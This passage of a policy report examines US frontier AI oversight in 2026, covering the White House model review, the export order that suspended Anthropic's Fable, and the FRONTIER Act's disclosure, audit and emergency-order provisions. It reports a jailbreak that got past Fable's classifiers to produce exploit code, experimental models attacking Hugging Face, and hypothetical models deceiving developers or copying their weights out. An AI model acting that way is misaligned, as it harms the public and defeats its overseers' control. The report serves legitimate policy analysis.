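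Congress can pay for more agency staff through its annual spending bills, without passing a new regulatory law, but hiring the right people may be harder. NHTSA needs engineers who understand driving software if it is to judge for itself whether a Waymo update has worked, and AI companies can offer those engineers far higher salaries.

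## Security review led by the White House

During 2026 the White House gained considerable influence over when and to whom companies release frontier models, although Congress passed no law granting it. This influence relies on a voluntary review with mostly secret rules, and on companies knowing that the government can take a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's Fable in June. Supporters want someone in government who can act against a dangerous model within hours. Critics on the left and the right call the result a de facto licensing system, and a bad one, because nobody outside it knows what a company must do to get permission.

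### From Mythos to the June order

The Trump administration had concentrated on removing rules for AI developers, but its approach began to change in April with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company shared only with a small group of defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. The administration then drafted an order on testing. It invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it, according to Tech Policy Press. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that Trump had rejected a draft giving officials 90 days with each model, and that cutting this to 30 days ended the opposition of David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump signed the 30-day version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

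Under the order, the NSA director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability and a classified threshold. A developer can ask for this decision while still building the model. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. According to the Federal Register text, no part of this process creates a mandatory licensing requirement.

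Just Security points out that the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although some press reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long partners may have exclusive access, or set a date for public release. A company and the government could, in principle, restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The order also does not specify what happens if officials and the developer still disagree after 30 days, though on paper the developer can go ahead.

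The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the design of this process. The Brennan Center doubts that they are ready. CISA, which helps to protect civilian networks, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Treasury understands threats to banks but has little wider expertise in AI. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role, but Commerce took the most forceful action of the year, before the classified tests were in place.

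### Fable and the letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners only and Fable 5 to the public. Both models were built on the same underlying system, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around these safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

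The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In Sacks's account, the jailbreak could help to make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

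Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, taking Fable offline denied attackers almost nothing, and an American export order could not restrict Kimi. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the letter contained no technical evidence to weigh against it.

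On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

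Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this work had been going on for nearly two years. Still, a dispute over two products ended in commitments that cover their successors, which suggests that an export letter can give the government considerable bargaining power.

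### Why answering a prompt may not be an export

BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, normally relies on a published list of controlled items. The list did not cover AI model weights, the billions of learned numbers that make a model work, because the administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have added them. Commerce instead sent an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately and requires no public comment.

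The regulation that Commerce cited only loosely supported the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulation concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use the models might serve.

Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule to apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States. If an engineer in California shares controlled technology with a Chinese colleague who lacks US permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to China. But the rule applies only if someone "releases" technology or source code, and it is doubtful that a person who chats with Fable receives either.

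Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any access to it. Weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

The government has a stronger argument for controlling outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. That could justify blocking those instructions, but it is a weak reason to stop a foreign user from using a model to summarise a contract. The letter also named the models, not particular outputs.

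The letter restricted access, the kind of control that the law supports least. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. This is consistent with its older opinions on remote access to software. A person who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such remote use, had passed only the House.

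Commerce's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is a convincing answer for ordinary users. A foreign company sending millions of prompts to copy a model would be a harder case, but the letter did not single out such companies.

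The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury has used it to limit cloud services for Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

The customer that sued over the letter, a start-up called Legion LegalTech, had built its product on Fable. On June 23 it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the complaint relied on both the emergency powers act and the export statute, and argued that Fable counts as informational material.

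No ruling had been reported by early December. Federal courts generally decide only live disputes, and the controls are gone, so the case may end without a ruling unless Legion can show that Commerce is likely to repeat the order. Until a court rules on the theory, the government can keep using it as a threat.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release to everyone. At the government's request it started with a limited preview for around 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported, and gave officials the companies' names. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend against cyberattacks. It still called the delay the strongest path to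 a wider release. On July 8 the administration approved the wider release, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's model off the market. According to the government, that competitor had turned down a similar request. The core of the de facto licensing argument is that a request works much like a licence requirement if companies expect to be punished for ignoring it. There has been only one such punishment, so nobody can be sure what would happen to the next company that refused, but few would want to take the risk.

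Officials completed the framework by its August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House chose not to publish it, although the June order classified only the tests and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the unclassified status of such materials "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry could not find out which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

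Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported leaked details of the framework. It described a covered model as one with closed code, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define the last two terms. During the review, developers would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions. Such a review would probably have missed the experimental OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

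The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares many smaller developers and researchers, but open models are the hardest to control because nobody can recall weights once they have spread. Export law has a similar gap, because it exempts software that a developer has distributed widely.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or how to tell whether a model was covered. One source summed up the official definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

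Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It sued on September 1, seeking the text, the list of participants and the legal basis, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

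The government did have to describe the records it was withholding. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving customers more than a month before they finished the framework. The government drew the partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, so the companies apparently proposed names and officials approved them. The government cited a draft executive order from May as its record on legal authority.

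On October 4, days after company leaders signed their voluntary accord at the White House meeting, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's office had no named role in the June order's review, so his appointment suggests that the intelligence agencies will have more say. But a task force cannot give itself legal powers, so it will need an agency such as BIS to act in order to stop a release.

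### The case for acting without Congress

The executive branch can act far faster than Congress. Fable had been public for three days when the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic switched the model off within hours. If a model really did let amateurs attack hospitals or power grids, waiting for a statute or an ordinary regulation would be reckless. A short delay can also be useful. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

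Officials also have information that companies lack. The NSA may know what foreign hackers are attempting and which weaknesses in American networks remain open. Publishing the exact tests could reveal to attackers what the government fears most, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. These are good reasons to classify a benchmark, but much weaker reasons to hide who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can contest it. The known trigger in Fable's case was a report by Amazon, not secret intelligence.

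Someone other than the developer also needs the power to block a model's release, because the developer earns money from releasing it while most of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on other people. Even critics of the June letter generally accept this. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that private companies should not decide what risks society must bear. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

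An export letter protects the public poorly because it restricts only foreigners. A company that could check its users' nationality in real time would have kept serving American customers, including criminals. If developers build such checks, the next letter may cut off allies and foreign researchers while leaving much of the domestic risk in place.

CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that the shutdown also harmed security by hurting defenders who had been using the models, angering Europeans and helping Chinese competitors.

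### Objections from left and right

Critics aligned with both parties complain that the review lacks criteria. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knows the requirements for approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the review an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

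This matters more because even a careful company can't be confident of passing every reasonable test. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, and it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases. If Anthropic is right, officials can find a reason to withdraw any frontier model and can choose which ones to withdraw.

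A company also has little chance of appeal. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, so a company must usually argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had received a request rather than an order.

Secrecy and discretion leave room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress warns that the White House could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival's go ahead, though it does not claim that either has happened. Just Security raises a less dramatic concern that is probably closer to the facts. It says the largest developers helped design the review and may prefer influencing officials privately to being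 bound by a law that treats everyone alike.

The fear of retaliation comes from the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February and March the government declared it a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that this violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the official record behind the blacklisting "slim".

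It is much less clear whether the June letter was part of the same campaign. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it publicly, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, with which it had better relations, to restrict GPT-5.6. It also lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. The letter looks more like an improvised response to a real worry, perhaps made harsher by bad relations with Anthropic, than pure revenge, but no one can rule revenge out without published reasons.

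### What critics would put in its place

The free-market James Madison Institute would rely on voluntary sharing with CAISI before release, which Loesel also backs, and would give the government no power to block a model. But Anthropic had already spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch, and the trouble started when the government still had concerns afterwards. Voluntary sharing does not settle who should decide in that situation.

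*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for standardised evaluation and proportionate remedies. This fits the Fable case well, because the eventual fix was a better classifier. Officials could perhaps have left the model online and required the classifier by a deadline, or had Anthropic block only the risky requests until it was ready.

Proportionate remedies require a way to measure severity. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since other models could do the same things. A public body would need to check the scores, because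 developers benefit from low ones.

Several critics want Congress to set out in law the government's power to block a model. Rozenshtein asks for meaningful standards and a defined process, while Anthropic asks for a transparent procedure grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but officials would have to disclose the decision and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. Officials could still act first and justify the decision afterwards, which would keep most of the speed that supporters value.

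The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could create an independent authority to test advanced models and possibly license them. It published the proposal on June 16, less than two weeks before the Supreme Court's FTC ruling made it much harder for Congress to keep such an authority independent of the White House.

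## The case for a federal law on disclosure, audits and emergency orders

Many critics of the White House review want Congress to decide what frontier developers must disclose and when the government may stop a model. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. Two more members of each party joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Supporters think companies should not be free to choose what they reveal about dangerous models, and that officials should have to give reasons for shutting one down.

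### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Any company that starts training such a model is a frontier developer. To enter either of two higher tiers, a company must meet thresholds for both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

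| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Public reports on new models, incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

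A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That looks like a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A model below the thresholds in a few years could be more dangerous than one above them today.

### Disclosure and outside checks

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of the developer's tests for catastrophic risk. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details, but it would have to explain why and send the Under Secretary a complete copy.

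A large developer would also have to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out its risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, how it protects model weights, and how it decides whether to use a model internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the developer would choose its own thresholds. The yearly audit would check only whether the developer had followed its framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

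Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it had responded, or planned to respond, to any recommendations.

Under the bill's unusual standard, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, for example, has an expected loss of $500 million. If its expected benefits were $2 billion, it would pass on a simple reading of the bill, although a 1% chance of such a disaster would alarm most people. The result would also depend heavily on who estimated the benefits.

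### What counts as an incident

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

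A developer would have to report incidents far smaller than this. A "critical safety incident" occurs if someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, if a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, or if the developer loses control of the model. It also occurs if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke deception.

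The developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

The July attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly count, whatever the cost of the damage, because the bill covers models that a company is still testing. Smaller escapes are harder to classify because the bill does not define loss of control. For example, it is unclear whether a developer would have to report an agent that bypassed one restriction before an engineer stopped it a minute later. A broad reading could overwhelm the office with trivial reports, while a narrow one would leave much of the judgement to the companies.

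### Duties and fines for a mid-sized developer

For example, a company might have $80 million in revenue, spend $1.2 billion on AI over 36 months, and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the computing threshold. It would meet both criteria for the large tier but fall far short of the very large tier.

It would have to do the following:

- publish a report with each new or substantially changed model
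- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk
- publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any major change within 30 days
- hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report
- send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months
- register each year, name its main owners and pay a fee

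It would not need an IVO. Registration is a condition of developing or operating a frontier model, but it isn't a licence in the usual sense, because the Under Secretary would not approve or reject it.

If hackers stole the model's weights and the company reported the theft 30 days late, it could owe $30 million, since the maximum fine is $1 million a day. That is 37.5% of its revenue for the three years, but only 2.5% of what it spent on AI. A developer funded mainly by investors could pay the fine, though it would hurt. The fine for failing to register would be much lower, at $10,000 a day, or $300,000 for 30 days.

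### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time.

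A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it was adequate. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the review would not be independent.

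A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding each time. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was unlawful or arbitrary, the usual and fairly deferential standard for reviewing agency decisions. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds.

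The bill would have improved on the June letter to Anthropic by requiring Commerce to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction, and send Congress the order within three days. Anthropic could have applied to have the order lifted and received an answer within 14 days. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, it is hard to see how Amazon's jailbreak posed a risk on the scale the bill requires.

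The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a single provisional order could have covered the whole episode before any ordinary court review. The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present for years before it causes harm, so the definition, read literally, would cover any model that already carried a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. This gives the Secretary far more room to act than the word "imminent" suggests.

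Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A company could sue over any other restriction based on that ground. This would make another improvised shutdown harder but not impossible, because officials could give a different reason. The June letter, for instance, relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence.

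A very large developer that ignored an emergency order for 30 days could owe up to $300 million, at a maximum of $10 million a day. For a company just over the tier's threshold, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, that is 6% of the total, or about two months' revenue. For one with revenue of $30 billion a year, it is less than four days' revenue. If the company kept running a model that brought in more than $10 million a day, the revenue from that model would cover the fine.

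The fine may matter less to the richest companies than the other penalties. A court would not need the usual proof of irreparable harm to order a company to comply. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could face up to ten years in prison, a risk few executives would take for a few weeks' revenue.

### From the June draft to the November revisions

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. The draft ran to more than 250 pages, according to the Cato Institute, and also dealt with education, jobs, cybersecurity and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

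The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier section. Their most important addition was the emergency power. They also shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and narrowed the override of state laws. In June, the list of catastrophic risks covered cyberattacks only when a model acted without meaningful human oversight. The revised list also includes help with cyber weapons.

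The July bill also closed a large loophole in the June draft, which covered only developers that had earned more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with no products could have trained frontier models without any duties under that draft. The company in the example above would also have been exempt if it had earned its $80 million evenly over three years. But the new tests are more lenient for some developers. A developer earning $600 million a year counted as large under the June draft, while under the July bill it would stay in the bottom tier until it had spent $1 billion on AI within 36 months.

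The July bill was weaker than the June draft in three ways. The June draft counted a failure of a model's safety measures as a critical safety incident, which would probably have covered Amazon's jailbreak of Fable. The July definition dropped this. It also required catastrophic harm to come from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would not count, despite totalling $2 billion. The sponsors also left out the June draft's protection for whistleblowers.

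The attack on Hugging Face soon led to calls to expand the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models and was pushing for a committee vote in September. Advancing any AI bill was proving difficult. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

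Trahan released a stronger version on November 19. In the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary. The revised bill creates an office whose head needs Senate confirmation, so senators could question the nominee and demand commitments. It also assigns evaluators to developers, which removes the most obvious way for a company to seek out a lenient evaluator.

The revised bill also allows corrective orders, which could require a company to fix a weak safeguard before the weakness became an emergency. The July text required a developer to respond to its evaluator's recommendations but not to follow them, though later regulations might have added that requirement. Under that text, the government had few options between a fine for breaking the rules and an emergency order.

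Finally, developers would have to report near misses. If a model tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a filter blocks it, nobody has lost control, so the July bill might not have required a report. But the attempt reveals almost as much about the model as a successful escape would, while the problem is still easy to fix.

### The SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose fines for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, Maloy says companies should "show they've done their homework" before powerful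 systems go into wide use. Jacobs described the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". That sounds narrower than the FRONTIER Act's definition, but the bill's final wording will matter more than a press release.

By early December the outline had become a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revised bill and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider Trahan's bill the least prescriptive of the three.

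The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a company to stop a model, on the assumption that the company can. The AI Kill Switch Act, the Lieu–Moran bill, concerns the shutdown mechanisms a company would need to carry out such an order. Requiring a working mechanism in advance seems a sensible addition, since an order is of little use once a model has escaped its developer's control. A mechanism inside the model might also fail if someone had stolen the weights and removed it.

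The two bills would also need coordination. Lieu and Moran's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, while the July FRONTIER Act reserves that power for Commerce in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July text, another law could authorise such action only if it referred expressly to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills as written, companies and officials could end up arguing during an emergency about which department was in charge.

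### Why supporters want a statute

Biden's reporting requirement did not survive a change of president, but a statute probably would. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This suggests that even an administration wary of regulation considers outside audits practical, but the next president could drop the demand on their first day in office.

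The July bill won praise from people who usually disagree about AI regulation. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation liked that it is light-touch and concentrates on a handful of companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thought outside evaluation could quickly build expertise beyond the executive branch and reveal how companies use their models internally.

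Trahan's office chose these statements, so they were likely to be favourable. But several of the supporters also asked for changes, and Bullock had criticised the sponsors' June draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far but judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. His later praise is therefore fairly good evidence that the sponsors had improved the bill.

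Other safety groups think disclosure and audits are not enough. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding safety standards, and that the government should set them. The July bill partly does this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, but its only limit on how dangerous a model may be is the loose comparison of risks and benefits.

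### What the companies propose

Leading developers support parts of this approach. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist. The same problem would affect the FRONTIER Act, which gives officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for assessments and rules for licensing evaluators.

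Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If officials took their full 180 days, assessments might not become compulsory until about 18 months after the bill became law. That would be slow for a technology changing this quickly, but the emergency power would apply from the start.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI and drafted its own bill. Its spokesperson said the draft contained proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government could block a model that risked causing more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

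Anthropic's draft bill otherwise has little in common with the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department's technical judgement. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

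After the events of June, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, but requiring a court case first could leave a dangerous model in use for days. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company could lose its main product for weeks before it saw a judge. Letting the Secretary act at once and giving the developer a court hearing within a week or so would probably be better than either. Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the section on state laws.

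### Gaps in the July text

The missing whistleblower protection is the easiest gap to fix, because the sponsors already wrote a section on it in June. The July bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so an employee could tell the government that a company was hiding one. But the bill would not stop the company from firing an employee it identified as the source. This omission is serious because employees are often the only people outside management who know about an incident inside a laboratory. None of the November changes described above would correct it.

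The complaint that the office has no power to investigate is partly right. The office could not issue subpoenas or send its own inspectors into a company. For very large developers it would have a decent substitute, because it could order a special assessment at any time and obtain the full report and supporting materials. It could not order one for smaller frontier developers. If one of them filed a vague incident report, the Under Secretary could write regulations requiring more detail in future reports, or the Justice Department could sue if it suspected a violation. Assigned evaluators would make these assessments more trustworthy, and reports of near misses would give officials more to follow up, but neither would let the office demand a company's records right after an accident.

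Money is another problem. The July bill lets the office charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registration. It sets aside nothing for engineers to read incident reports or check evaluators' work. Congress often creates an office in one law and funds it in another, so the money may come later, but the office could easily spend its first years understaffed. A confirmed head might argue for a budget more effectively than one appointed by the Secretary alone, but a wider fee would be more reliable. If five very large developers shared the cost of a $100 million budget, each would pay $20 million a year, about 0.6% of the yearly AI spending needed to qualify for that tier.

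The last gap is that the Secretary would never have to act. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case within 72 hours, but the Secretary could ignore the referral without giving a reason. Below the top tier, there would be no IVO to make a referral. State attorneys general could sue over missing reports or audits, which offers some protection if the federal government does not act, but they could not issue emergency orders. Officials might be more willing to issue corrective orders, which are milder, but they would not have to.

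When an evaluator refers a model to the Secretary, the law should require a written decision within a few days, with a copy to Congress. The Secretary could decide to do nothing, but would have to explain why before anyone knew whether the evaluator was right. Forcing the Secretary to block every referred model would be a mistake, because evaluators will sometimes be wrong.

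## The case for letting states set stricter rules

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and these laws already require some of what the FRONTIER Act would. Supporters of the state laws want any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, while the White House and much of the industry want it to set the maximum that states can require.

### What the three laws require

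Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, later became a target of AI industry campaign spending. Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The table compares the enacted texts, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

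| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
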